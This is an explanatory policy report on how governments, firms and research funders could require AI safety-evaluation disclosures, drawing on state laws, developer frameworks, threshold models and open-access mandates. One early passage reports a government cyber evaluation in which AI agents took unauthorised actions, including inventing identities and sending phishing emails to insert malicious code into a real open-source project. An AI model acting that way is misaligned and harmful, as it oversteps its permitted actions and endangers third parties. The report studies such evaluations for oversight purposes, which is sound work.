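# How large buyers and funders of AI could make safety evaluation and disclosure standard practice

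## What are safety-evaluation disclosures, and who could demand them?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do or cause serious harm, or how well its safeguards work. A disclosure gives the methods and results of such tests to someone outside the company, such as a buyer, a regulator or the public. Developers, the companies that train AI models, run most of these tests themselves. For years they also decided alone how much to report. A few laws have only recently begun to change that for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Governments, large firms and research funders could also demand test results, because they pay for a great deal of AI and could refuse to pay until they have seen them.

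### The tests and the documents

An evaluation of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks starts from a scenario of harm. Meta's safety framework, for example, describes an AI system that breaks into a company-sized network from start to finish without human help, even though the network is fully patched and requires more than a password to log in. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that of twelve developers, only Meta and xAI publish scenarios this concrete. The evaluator then typically builds a practice network, gives the model the tools an attacker would have, runs it many times and records how far each run gets. If the model passes a threshold that the developer set beforehand, the developer is supposed to add safeguards before release.

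The value of a safety evaluation depends heavily on how hard the evaluator tries. A criminal would retrain the model a little, connect it to other software and keep retrying, so a less thorough test makes the model look safer than it is. Stelling and colleagues found no sign in five of the twelve developers' frameworks that the company matches its testing effort to that of a realistic attacker.

Buyers also need to know the settings used in a test to interpret its results. Between 25 and 28 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran cyber evaluations on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the worst case, it invented identities and sent phishing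 emails to get malicious code into a real open-source project. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, but it ran with its built-in filters against cyber misuse switched off. A buyer who saw only the count would not know that Sol's result describes the model without those filters, which is not what most customers use.

Results like these can reach outsiders through a system card (also called a model card), which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and test results. System cards vary a lot in depth, even between models from the same company, which is one reason Stelling and colleagues left them out of their scoring. They also tend to cover a model's abilities more fully than its risks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all leading developers report scores on capability tests, while reporting on tests of safety, fairness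 and the like remains sparse; the average score on one index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

A safety framework is a company-wide policy that stays in force from one model to the next. It lists the harms the company watches for, the level of ability at which each becomes dangerous, the safeguards required at that level, and who decides whether to release a model. Its core is a set of if-then rules that match each level of ability to a minimum level of protection. A good framework also commits the company to stop development or release when it cannot provide the required protection.

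In a third-party audit, an organisation that is neither the developer nor the buyer examines the developer's claims. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the most detailed legal description so far of what an audit should include. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material departures and the reasons for them, assesses the company's internal controls, and explains the audit's methods and what information the auditor saw. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the findings.

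### Who sees the results

A customer under a confidentiality agreement can receive test logs that a developer would never publish, ask about the exact version it is buying, and sue if the answers turn out to be false. But only that customer gets the information, and a small one may lack the staff to interpret it. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for a similar kind of disclosure. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that developers who sign the code keep standard documentation of each model for at least ten years and supply it on request to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build on the model. The documentation covers licensing, technical specifications, training data, computing power and energy use, which is useful to an engineer but mostly irrelevant to someone worried about misuse.

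A government can demand more than most customers can and punish false answers, but it can also keep what it learns confidential. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* runs the confidential portal that receives them. New York exempts its equivalent reports from public-records requests, so a hospital choosing between two vendors could not use such a request to get them. Other governments see the reports only if New York chooses to share them. Narayan (2026) proposed in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states share such reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

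Published evaluations reach everyone, including small buyers, academics who can spot a badly designed test, and rival developers who can try to do better. A group of experts advising California hoped for this kind of competition, and Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) summarises their view that outside risk assessments combined with transparency could start a "race to the top". But public documents leave out much of what an expert would want to check, because developers have trade secrets to protect and a full account of how a model helped with a weapon would itself be dangerous.

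### Buyers, funders and their terms

Government purchasers sign large contracts, usually under published rules, so a term they adopt reaches every bidder at once. Large companies that buy or resell models negotiate in private. A software firm that builds a developer's model into its own product is both a customer and a vendor (a company that sells an AI product, whether or not it trained the model inside), so it can both make demands and receive them. Research funders pay universities and small laboratories, some of which train or modify models, and can make testing a condition of a grant. Investors can ask for disclosures before they put money in. Their number may soon grow, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing stock-market listings in August 2026, according to Wright. Investors and corporate customers have reason to ask because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, investors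 are exposed to the risks of what they finance, and customers may inherit legal liability along with the product.

An invented case illustrates the terms for what such actors can do. Suppose a state health department buying an AI assistant for its clinics asks vendors for safety-evaluation results as a *condition*, something a buyer or funder requires in return for a contract or grant. If the department rejects every bid without results, the condition is a *floor*. If it considers all bids but gives ten extra points to those with results, it is using a *discriminator*. The winning vendor probably licensed its model and never ran the dangerous tests itself, so the department adds a *flow-down*, a term that the main contractor must pass on to its own suppliers, which requires the model's developer to provide the results too. A year later, a rival vendor that sells nothing to the state starts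 publishing the same results because private hospitals have come to expect them. This is *spillover*, the adoption of a practice by actors on whom nobody imposed the condition. The department could instead have accepted an *attestation*, a statement signed by the vendor that the assistant meets the requirement, with no outside check. That would have cost everyone less but told the department very little.

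### What the law requires in late 2026

Three US states have closely similar laws on disclosure by frontier developers. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of the law known as SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information meets the reporting requirement. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, contains most of the same requirements, and Illinois's SB 315 adds the yearly audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the audit as part of a broader shift from companies' own reports to independent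 verification.

The table's dates, deadlines and penalties come from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, except for the Californian penalty, which comes from Stelling and colleagues.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
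| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | not required | not required | yearly |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Paypers reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help New York State review the frameworks that companies submit.

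In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose "systemic risk". Those who sign it must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

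Enforcement has started. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists independent external evaluations among the subjects they cover. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. The Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which are closer to an ordinary buyer's concerns, will not apply until December 2027.

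US federal law has no general requirement for developers to make comparable disclosures, though individual federal contracts may require some from vendors. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give agencies access to certain models up to 30 days before release, according to Mintz's *AI* (2026). A bipartisan draft bill from the same month would require third-party audits nationally and block state laws on AI development for three years.

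These laws leave out much that a buyer could ask for. They require only summaries, so developers can keep their methods and full results private. The state laws define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a few listed kinds, which excludes a clinic's AI assistant giving one patient a dangerous dose. They cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must report on risk assessments. A smaller frontier developer has to publish little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license or build on someone else's model have no duties as frontier developers. As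 a result, nobody has to test the finished product that the clinic buys.

The Illinois audit will not close these gaps either, because it covers compliance with the law, which largely means whether a developer followed its own framework and published the required documents. A developer could pass even if no one outside the company had repeated any of its tests.

### What developers have promised

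The wording of developers' frameworks therefore matters a great deal. New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and California's law has a similar penalty, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. An awkward side effect is that companies can limit what they can be fined for by promising less.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores for commitments to share evaluation results varied much more, from 0% to 77%. These scores measure how firm and complete a promise is, not what share of its results a company publishes. Anthropic got the 77% for committing to give summaries to the public, its staff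 and its board, and to inform government bodies. OpenAI and Microsoft each got 64%. Google DeepMind got 43%. Its framework describes the company as "aiming" to inform governments when a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk to the public, but does not commit it to publishing results.

The researchers acknowledge that the grades have limits. The grades assess written policies, and a company's practice can be better or worse than its policy. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, too late for the scoring, so its 77% applies to the previous version.

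A company that adopted the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That may be the most useful figure for a buyer, because it means much of what a buyer might want is something at least one developer has already promised in writing, and a vendor would struggle to call it impossible. But all twelve developers scored zero on letting outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, so a buyer who wanted that would have to be the first to get it.

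## Why would smaller actors follow a few large ones?

The first buyer to ask for something that no developer offers takes a risk. Vendors may refuse to bid or charge more, and other buyers may never ask for the same thing. A condition that changed only this buyer's own suppliers would do little about untested AI in general. Economists, sociologists and political scientists have proposed several reasons why others might follow, and the reason affects how long compliance lasts and how useful it is. A vendor that complies to keep a customer will probably stop when the customer stops asking, while one that complies because its rivals do may go on for years producing documents that contain little useful information.

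### One test, many customers

Most of the cost of a safety evaluation comes from building the test, running the model many times and working out what happened. Sending the finished report to another customer costs almost nothing, so a vendor that has tested its product for one group of buyers has little reason to withhold the results from the rest, unless they reflect badly on the product.

The first group of buyers needs to be large enough that a vendor would lose at least as much profit by refusing their requirements as it would spend on evaluation and disclosure. Suppose a vendor earns $20m a year from an AI product and keeps 30% of it, or $6m, as profit. Evaluation and disclosure would cost $0.9m a year, and if the vendor refused, it would lose every buyer that requires the results and keep all the others. It would therefore comply once the requiring buyers made up 15% of its revenue,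 since they would then provide $0.9m of its profit. The buyers who provide the other 85% could then have the same results without requiring them. In general, the share of revenue needed is the cost of evaluation and disclosure divided by the vendor's total profit.

A vendor with $2m in revenue and the same margin makes only $0.6m in profit, so it wouldn't pay $0.9m for testing even if all its customers insisted. But if a shared template with ready-made tests cut the cost to $0.1m, it would comply once about the same share of its customers insisted as for the larger vendor.

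| Invented vendor | Yearly profit | Yearly cost of evaluation and disclosure | Share of revenue at which it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m revenue | $6m | $0.9m | 15% |
| $2m revenue | $0.6m | $0.9m | never |
| $2m revenue, shared template | $0.6m | $0.1m | about 17% |

Buyers gain a lot by asking for the same test. Suppose three customers each bring in 6% of the larger vendor's revenue. If each wants a different $0.9m test, each test protects only $0.36m of profit, and the vendor refuses all three. If they agree on one test, it protects $1.08m and the vendor runs it. The share of revenue needed also depends on the kind of condition. The 15% figure is for a floor, where a vendor without results always loses the sale. A discriminator that changes the winner in only one bid out of three would triple the share to 45%.

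The calculation depends on buyers walking away from vendors that don't comply, which is probably its weakest assumption. A hospital that has already trained its staff on one product will be tempted to make an exception. The calculation also ignores the chance that bad results drive away other customers, which would make a vendor that expects bad results hold out for longer. If fixed cost drives compliance, large vendors should comply before small ones, and those with few sales to the buyers imposing the requirement should hold out. Customers who never asked for the same document should also end up receiving it.

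### Waiting for someone else to start

Sometimes nobody makes a change that nearly everyone would welcome. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner called this "excess inertia" in a 1985 paper on technical standards. They modelled firms that could switch to a better standard but would suffer if they switched alone. When all the firms prefer the new standard and know that the others do too, they all switch. But when each is unsure how keen the others are, only a very keen firm will go first, hoping that others follow. A moderately keen firm will wait for another to switch before it does. If all the firms are only moderately keen, none of them switches, although all would have been better off if they had switched together.

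Safety evaluation could be held back because buyers, evaluators and vendors are each waiting for the others. A hospital group may hesitate to require evaluation results from AI vendors because few vendors have them and few independent evaluators could check them. Evaluators don't hire more staff because few buyers ask for results, and vendors see no reason to prepare for a demand that may never come. A large buyer could end the wait by announcing a firm date after which it will buy only AI systems that have evaluation results. This kind of coordination is one possible explanation for why private developers certified more green buildings after some cities required certification for municipal buildings.

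Talking can also help, but Farrell and Saloner found that it has limits. When firms all want to switch, saying so is enough to get them to do it. When some would gain from the switch and others would lose, talking can make the inertia worse. A vendor that expects its product to test badly would lose from the switch, and an announcement won't persuade it otherwise.

If the real obstacle is that each actor is waiting for the others, then buyers, vendors and evaluators should all start adopting the practice soon after a credible commitment, including some who had privately said they favoured it. The practice should also continue after the requirement ends, because no one gains by abandoning it alone. Under the fixed-cost account, by contrast, the $20m vendor would drop its $0.9m test as soon as buyers stopped requiring it.

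### Passing the condition down a contract

Suppliers have a reason to accept a flow-down term even if they aren't enthusiastic about it, because those that reject it lose the business. Research funders can create a similar incentive when the terms of a grant to a university also bind the laboratories it pays.

The cost of testing an AI model can fall on its developer, which can bear it more easily than the small vendors that build on the model. Suppose fifty vendors build products on one developer's model, and each would have to spend $0.9m to test the model for dangerous abilities. Separately, they would spend $45m in total on nearly identical work. The developer could do it once for $0.9m and give all fifty the results. Vendors would still have to do some of the testing, because the developer couldn't test the finished products. A clinic's assistant, for example, has its own instructions,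 data and connections to other software.

The weak point is that a ten-person company has little bargaining power, so it can't easily make a frontier developer hand over its test results, even if its contract with a health department requires them. The developer will make its own version of the 15% calculation, based on how much of its revenue comes through such companies. A company that can't get the results may drop the contract or sign an attestation based on whatever the developer has already published.

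A flow-down should be easy to recognize because adoption follows the contracts. The main contractor's suppliers adopt the new practice, often with the same wording, while similar firms outside the chain don't. If those outside firms adopt it too, something other than the flow-down is influencing them.

### Copying and pressure

One possible reason is imitation. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike. In the "coercive" process, an organisation gives way to pressure from those it depends on, such as a funder or a regulator. In the "mimetic" process, organisations copy others, mostly when they are unsure what works. In the "normative" process, people with the same professional training move between employers and bring their habits with them.

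All of these can operate on one organisation at once. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells one of the cases behind the theory, that of the New York public television station WNET. The station relied on government money, which the Reagan administration had slashed, so it had good reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It had many small, independent departments, and consultants then advised it to run itself from the top down so that it would seem modern. It ended up looking like other broadcasters. In this account, the consultants supplied the new structure, and the funder contributed by making the station anxious enough to want their advice.

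AI vendors have many reasons to copy each other's safety evaluations. There is little agreement on what a good evaluation looks like, so a manager who has to produce one on a deadline will probably start from whatever the market leader published. Law firms and auditors will also reuse templates from one client to the next. This copying could spread bad practices as quickly as good ones.

There is decent evidence that organisations copy each other. *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (Heugens and Lander, 2007) pooled the results of many earlier studies and found strong support for imitation as a cause of similarity, but only mixed support for coercive and normative pressure. This slightly weakens the case that a large buyer can change its own vendors, because its direct hold over them is coercive. It strengthens the case that vendors who sell the buyer nothing may follow anyway. However,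 organisations that conformed tended to improve their symbolic performance, roughly how they look to others, but not their substantive performance.

Firms can imitate only what they can see, so imitation works better with published results than with confidential ones. It should also be visible in the documents firms publish. For example, a company that makes transcription software might include a long section on biological weapons because a frontier developer's system card has one.

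### When refusal needs an excuse

Political scientists have described a similar process among governments. A new norm starts with a few committed campaigners, who persuade some states to adopt it. If enough states do, adoption speeds up in what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called a "norm cascade". Early adopters and international organisations praise the states that join and criticise those that don't, and governments go along partly to look legitimate and partly to be thought well of. Eventually the norm becomes so ordinary that hardly anyone discusses it.

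Votes for women followed this pattern. The Seneca Falls convention in the United States demanded the vote for women in 1848, but only twenty countries had granted it by 1930. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries did so without it. Support for a ban on anti-personnel land mines grew much faster. About 60 states supported the ban by May 1997, and more than 120 had signed the treaty by the end of that year.

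In both cases the change sped up once roughly a third of the world's states had joined. A third is not a reliable rule, since it comes from a small number of cases and nobody has a good theory of why the tipping point falls there. It also mattered which states joined. Britain and France produced land mines, so their decision to support the ban in mid-1997 counted for more than a promise from a country that had no mines to give up. The norm spread even though the United States stayed out. For AI, the equivalent of Britain and France would be buyers that spend heavily on frontier models and would find it hard to go without them.

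Companies may care less than states about esteem when it costs them money. But they care about their standing with customers, staff and investors, and a clear written condition makes it easier to criticise a company that falls short. It is hard to shame a vendor for withholding "adequate" test results when nobody has agreed what adequate means. Praise may matter more than shame at the start. The wish to be seen as a leader seems to have driven much of the early support for the campaigns against land mines and cluster munitions. The signs of a norm cascade would be that late adopters take up the practice without pressure from customers, and that the few vendors that refuse feel obliged to explain themselves in public.

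### How many have to move first?

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives a simple way to work out whether a practice will spread through a group or stall. Each person has a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks, so a threshold can reflect money, fear, principle or a mix of these.

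Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the second person, and the two of them bring in the third, until everyone is rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

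The same thing can happen with buyers. Suppose the $20m vendor has ten customers that each bring in 10% of its revenue. One customer that requires test results falls short of the 15% the vendor needs, and gets a refusal. Two make up 20%, and get the results. A cautious customer that wants to see the vendor comply before it commits will therefore wait until two others have moved. Others will wait longer, perhaps because they have nobody on staff who could read the results. Let their thresholds, again invented, be:

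0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first buyer adopts the condition alone. Everyone else needs at least two adopters, so the process stops at one. But suppose a second buyer agrees to commit together with the first, which turns one of the 2s into a 0:

0, 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

Two buyers now adopt the condition at the start. The buyer that was waiting for two adopters then joins, which makes three, so the buyer waiting for three joins too, and so on until all ten have adopted it. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.4.

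Both results follow from one rule. Let F(x) be the share of the group with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) the share that has joined by round t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the stalled case, 10% of buyers have joined and exactly 10% have a threshold of 10% or less, so no one else joins. With two founders, 20% have joined and 30% have a threshold of 20% or less, so another 10% join in the next round.

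Two founders won't always be enough. If the thresholds were 0, 0, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, adoption would stop at three buyers, because the next won't join until four others have. Persuading one of the buyers with a threshold of 4 to join at the outset would lead all ten to adopt. A larger founding group gets past more gaps of this kind, even if nobody knows beforehand exactly where they are.

Granovetter modelled crowds of 100 people, each with a threshold: the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. As they become more varied, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. No survey of buyers' attitudes would be precise enough to show which side of such a jump an industry is on. A condition may therefore fail to spread despite having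 many sympathisers, or spread widely with few enthusiasts.

Chance also matters. If crowds of 100 form at random from a city whose thresholds are as evenly spread as the first crowd's, more than half the time either nobody riots or only one person does, because the crowd has no one with a threshold of 0 or no one with a threshold of 1. Buyers who organise in advance don't have to rely on chance for the right first movers.

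Granovetter reports one real test of the model. David Dozier studied when women in 23 Korean villages took up family planning. He used 18 of the villages to estimate what determines a woman's threshold, then predicted the outcome in the other five. The model predicted far better than standard methods when the estimates explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less than half. Even the good predictions call for caution, because they relied partly on information that researchers could not have collected before the period being predicted.

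### Why a few large buyers have an advantage

The example assumes ten equal buyers, but real buyers differ enormously in size. A buyer that provides 20% of the vendor's revenue gets the test results without a partner. It may also have more influence on other buyers. Granovetter allows for this by giving some people's actions extra weight, as when a friend counts for twice as much as a stranger. If the other nine buyers count the first adopter as two, the sequence that stalled continues until all ten have adopted, without a second founder.

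Few buyers in a market served by frontier developers are that large, so joint action matters. Two or three big organisations can negotiate with each other much more easily than fifty small ones. Each can make its promise depend on the others', so that none risks being the only one to set a condition and having vendors ignore it. They can also agree on one test, which keeps the vendor's cost at $0.9m instead of a multiple of that.

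However, other buyers have to know about the commitment. Granovetter points out that people may hold back because they can't see how many others have already acted. If ten hospitals each obtain test results under a confidentiality agreement, each may think it is the only one asking.

There is also a free-rider problem. Once the first two buyers persuade the vendor to publish, the other eight can read the results without requiring anything. That is fine for this vendor's customers, but it puts no pressure on vendors that sell little to the first two buyers.

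### Exit and empty compliance

In Granovetter's basic model, nobody who joins ever leaves, but buyers do leave. A new administration might drop the condition, or a hospital might find that too few vendors bid. Suppose all ten buyers have adopted and one of the two founders withdraws. The buyer with a threshold of 9 now sees only eight others, so it leaves too. The buyer with a threshold of 8 leaves next, and so on until only the other founder remains. In practice the collapse would be slower, since vendors would already have built their tests and buyers would have got used to reading them. But if the cascade depends on a government's continued support, losing that support could still undo it.

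Vendors can also leave: the $2m vendor facing a $0.9m bill will stop selling to the buyers that impose the condition, and each vendor that leaves makes the condition more expensive for those buyers.

The model's more serious omission is that it does not distinguish a buyer that gets real test results from one that gets a worthless form. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations often adopt the formal structures others expect of them but keep those structures separate from their actual work. People then assume good faith and do not inspect the work closely.

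If a signed attestation costs $20,000 to prepare, the $20m vendor will provide one once the buyers that ask for it make up about 0.3% of its revenue. It will do real testing only once that share reaches 15%. If buyers accept either, attestations will spread far faster than testing.

Checking evaluations can make honest testing more profitable than faking, and larger groups of buyers also have an advantage here. Suppose buyers who provide 30% of the vendor's revenue require a real evaluation, which puts $1.8m of its profit at stake. Faking the evaluation saves $0.88m. If being caught costs the vendor all of those buyers for the year and nothing else, honest testing pays only when the chance of being caught is above 49%. If the buyers provide 60% of revenue, a chance of about one in four would be enough, provided that they share what they find and all drop the vendor.

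Even real and widespread testing wouldn't prove that anyone had followed the large buyers. Granovetter borrows an example from Max Weber in which people on a street all open their umbrellas at once because it has started to rain, not because they are watching each other. Similarly, if more large frontier developers now give customers summaries of their risk assessments, the reason may be California's law, which requires them to publish such summaries anyway. To show that a buyer's condition caused a change, researchers would need to find vendors that changed although no law applied to them, and compare them with similar vendors whose customers and competitors had never faced the condition.

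## How did funders' and journals' requirements spread through science?

Researchers can compare how scientists behaved before and after a funder or journal changed its terms, because databases record when almost every article appeared, who paid for the research and whether anyone can read it for free. Some requirements worked quickly. One funder's rule changed what tens of thousands of researchers did with their articles, and a rule at 12 medical journals changed how companies and universities start clinical trials. But requirements to share research data have mostly led researchers to publish statements about their data rather than the data itself.

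### A request, then a requirement

Most scientific journals used to charge readers, so taxpayers often couldn't read research they had paid for. Open access means anyone can read an article online for free. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose grants lead to about 80,000 articles a year, at first made open access voluntary. From May 2005 it asked researchers to put a copy of each article in PubMed Central, its free online archive. They could delay the release by up to a year to protect the journal's subscriptions.

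Open Access News' *NIH report to Congress* (2006) states that researchers deposited just under 4% of articles in the first eight months, or 1,636 out of 43,000. Most researchers probably had no reason to bother, though some may have worried about upsetting a journal. Effort can't explain the low rate, because NIH (2009) found that a deposit took about ten minutes. Researchers also didn't have to wait for others to go first.

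The agency's own advisers urged it in November 2005 to turn the request into a requirement, according to NNLM's *Update on the NIH Public Access Policy* (2006). Congress ordered this in December 2007, and the new rule covered articles that journals accepted from 7 April 2008. Depositing became a term of every grant. Researchers also had to give the archive's reference number whenever they cited one of their NIH-funded articles in an application or progress report, which made a missing deposit easy to spot. In the first five months the NIH collected an estimated 56% of articles, compared with 19% over the whole voluntary period. (The 19% is higher than the earlier 4% because it runs to the end of 2007 and includes deposits from all sources.)

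A general trend towards openness could have produced some of this rise. *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention* (Bryan and Ozcan, 2021) tested this by comparing NIH-funded articles with articles that had no NIH funding. The mandate raised free access to NIH-funded articles by 50 percentage points relative to the others. A general trend would have raised access to both groups, so this is the best evidence that a funder's condition changed behaviour by itself. Patents also began to cite NIH-funded research 12% to 27% more often, so people outside universities seem to have used the articles.

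The requirement also changed what publishers did, although it did not bind them. NIH reported that after the law passed, many more publishers signed agreements to deposit articles themselves, and hundreds of journals came to deposit every NIH-funded article without the author doing anything. This fits the fixed-cost explanation, because one arrangement by a publisher serves thousands of authors.

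Publishers had fought the mandate, and one member of the industry suggested that journals might stop accepting articles subject to it. In *Mandating Access*, Staudt (2019) tested this by comparing about a million NIH articles with several sets of similar articles. After the mandate, NIH articles became up to 2% more likely to appear in subscription journals. Staudt had no data on submissions, so some journals may have received more NIH articles and accepted a smaller share of them. But journals clearly did not refuse such articles in general. Staudt also found that the mandate probably raised citations from other researchers by less than 8%, presumably because most of them already had subscriptions.

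### Holding back money

By 2012 the growth in compliance at the NIH seemed to be levelling off (Poynder, 2012). The Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity, had required open access before the NIH did, yet only 55% of the articles it funded complied in March 2012. That June it announced that it would withhold the last instalment of a grant, typically 10% of the total, from researchers who broke the rule. Bio-IT World's *Wellcome Trust Gets Tough With Grantees Who Spurn Open Access* (2012) adds that Wellcome would also ignore articles that weren't free to read when judging a researcher's record in later applications.

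Wellcome withheld 63 payments in about a year, according to Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (2014). The NIH began delaying payments in July 2013 but kept no count of them. Compliance rose by 14 percentage points at Wellcome and 7 at the NIH. Neither figure has a comparison group, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. Sixty-three payments is also a small number for one of the world's largest research funders, so the threat of losing money probably raised compliance more than the penalties themselves did.

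A Canadian case offers limited evidence of what happens when a funder relaxes its rule. In 2015 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, which had required authors to archive their articles immediately, began letting them wait up to 12 months. Scaffidi, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Do authors of research funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research*, checked 851 articles the institutes had funded by hand and found that the share that was free to read fell from 79.6% in 2014 to 70.3% in 2017. But the share was 76.5% for 2014 and 2015 combined and 74.5% for 2016 and 2017 combined, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

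| What the funder did | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| NIH turned its request into a requirement (2008) | 19% | 56% |
| NIH began delaying payments (2013) | 75% | 82% |
| Wellcome began withholding payments (announced 2012) | 55% | 69% |
| Canadian health funder relaxed its rule (2015) | 79.6% | 70.3% |

The rows use different measures, so comparisons are mainly useful within each row. Moving from asking to requiring was followed by a far larger change than moving from requiring to punishing, though the second move started from a higher level and had to reach the more reluctant researchers.

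Penalties on researchers couldn't fix every failure. Information Today's *Wellcome Trust warns publishers over OA failings* reports that Wellcome and five other medical funders paid over £765,000 in publication fees for almost 400 articles from 2014–15 that never appeared in the archive. Larger publishers were among the worst offenders. A researcher who has already paid a publisher has little leverage over it, much like the ten-person AI company that needs test results from a frontier developer. Wellcome responded by warning the publishers directly that it might cut its support for journals that mix free and subscription articles.

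### More funders, and Plan S

The NIH was the largest early funder to require open access, but not the first. Besides Wellcome, the UK Research Councils, the European Research Council and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute all required it by the time the NIH's mandate began (Varmus 2008, *Progress toward Public Access to Science*). By 2018 at least 50 funders had some form of open-access policy.

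That year a group of mostly European funders launched Plan S, a joint commitment to require researchers to make articles free as soon as they appear. It took effect in 2021. Céspedes, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Funders' open access mandates*, counted 148 funders with open-access policies in an international registry in September 2025. The true number is probably higher, since the registry included only 18 of the 29 Plan S funders. The NIH had allowed a 12-month delay before articles became free, but ended it in July 2025, after a White House memo had told federal agencies to update their policies.

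No funder could force another to join, so this growth looks more like the result of imitation or a norm cascade than of pressure. Plan S also resembles the organised founding group in the threshold model, because its members committed together. However, the number of policies measures only adoption by funders, and researchers may not have followed the rules.

In 2018, Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto published the first large check of compliance, covering 1.3 million articles subject to 12 funders' mandates. About two-thirds were free to read, according to the extract in Price (2018), in *New Article*. The rate was around 90% for the NIH and Wellcome but only 23% for Canada's social sciences and humanities funder. Compliance was higher in health research and among funders that monitored it and attached financial consequences, had a dedicated archive, or allowed no delay. The NIH and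 Wellcome had several of these advantages, so their high rates don't show how much withholding payments contributed.

The percentages in that study are also uncertain. It put the Canadian health funder's share of free papers at 40% for 2017, but the later hand count found 70%. Automated searches miss many free copies, and some delays on free access had probably expired before the hand count.

Céspedes and colleagues extended the analysis to 36 funders in 20 countries. They compared about 5 million articles from those funders with more than 10 million that had other funding and about 10 million that reported none. Until 2020, roughly three-quarters of articles required a subscription to read, and the open share then rose steeply. Articles from the 36 funders were more likely to be open than those with other funding in every broad field except the arts and humanities. But the open share also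 rose among articles that reported no funding.

Mandates don't explain the whole rise in open access, because unfunded articles became more open too. The rise also began in 2020, a year before Plan S took effect, and publishers made some articles free during the pandemic. Funded articles were more often open, but that may be partly because some grants cover publication fees.

But the unfunded articles are a poor comparison group, because mandates may have changed them too. Many universities now have "read-and-publish" deals, which combine subscriptions and publication fees in one contract. A researcher with no grant can then publish openly under a deal that the university signed partly to satisfy other researchers' funders. Plan S encouraged these deals by accepting articles in subscription journals only if a deal covers the journal or a free copy goes into an archive. When an unfunded article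 becomes free in this way, the mandates are partly responsible, but a simple comparison of funded and unfunded articles makes them look less effective.

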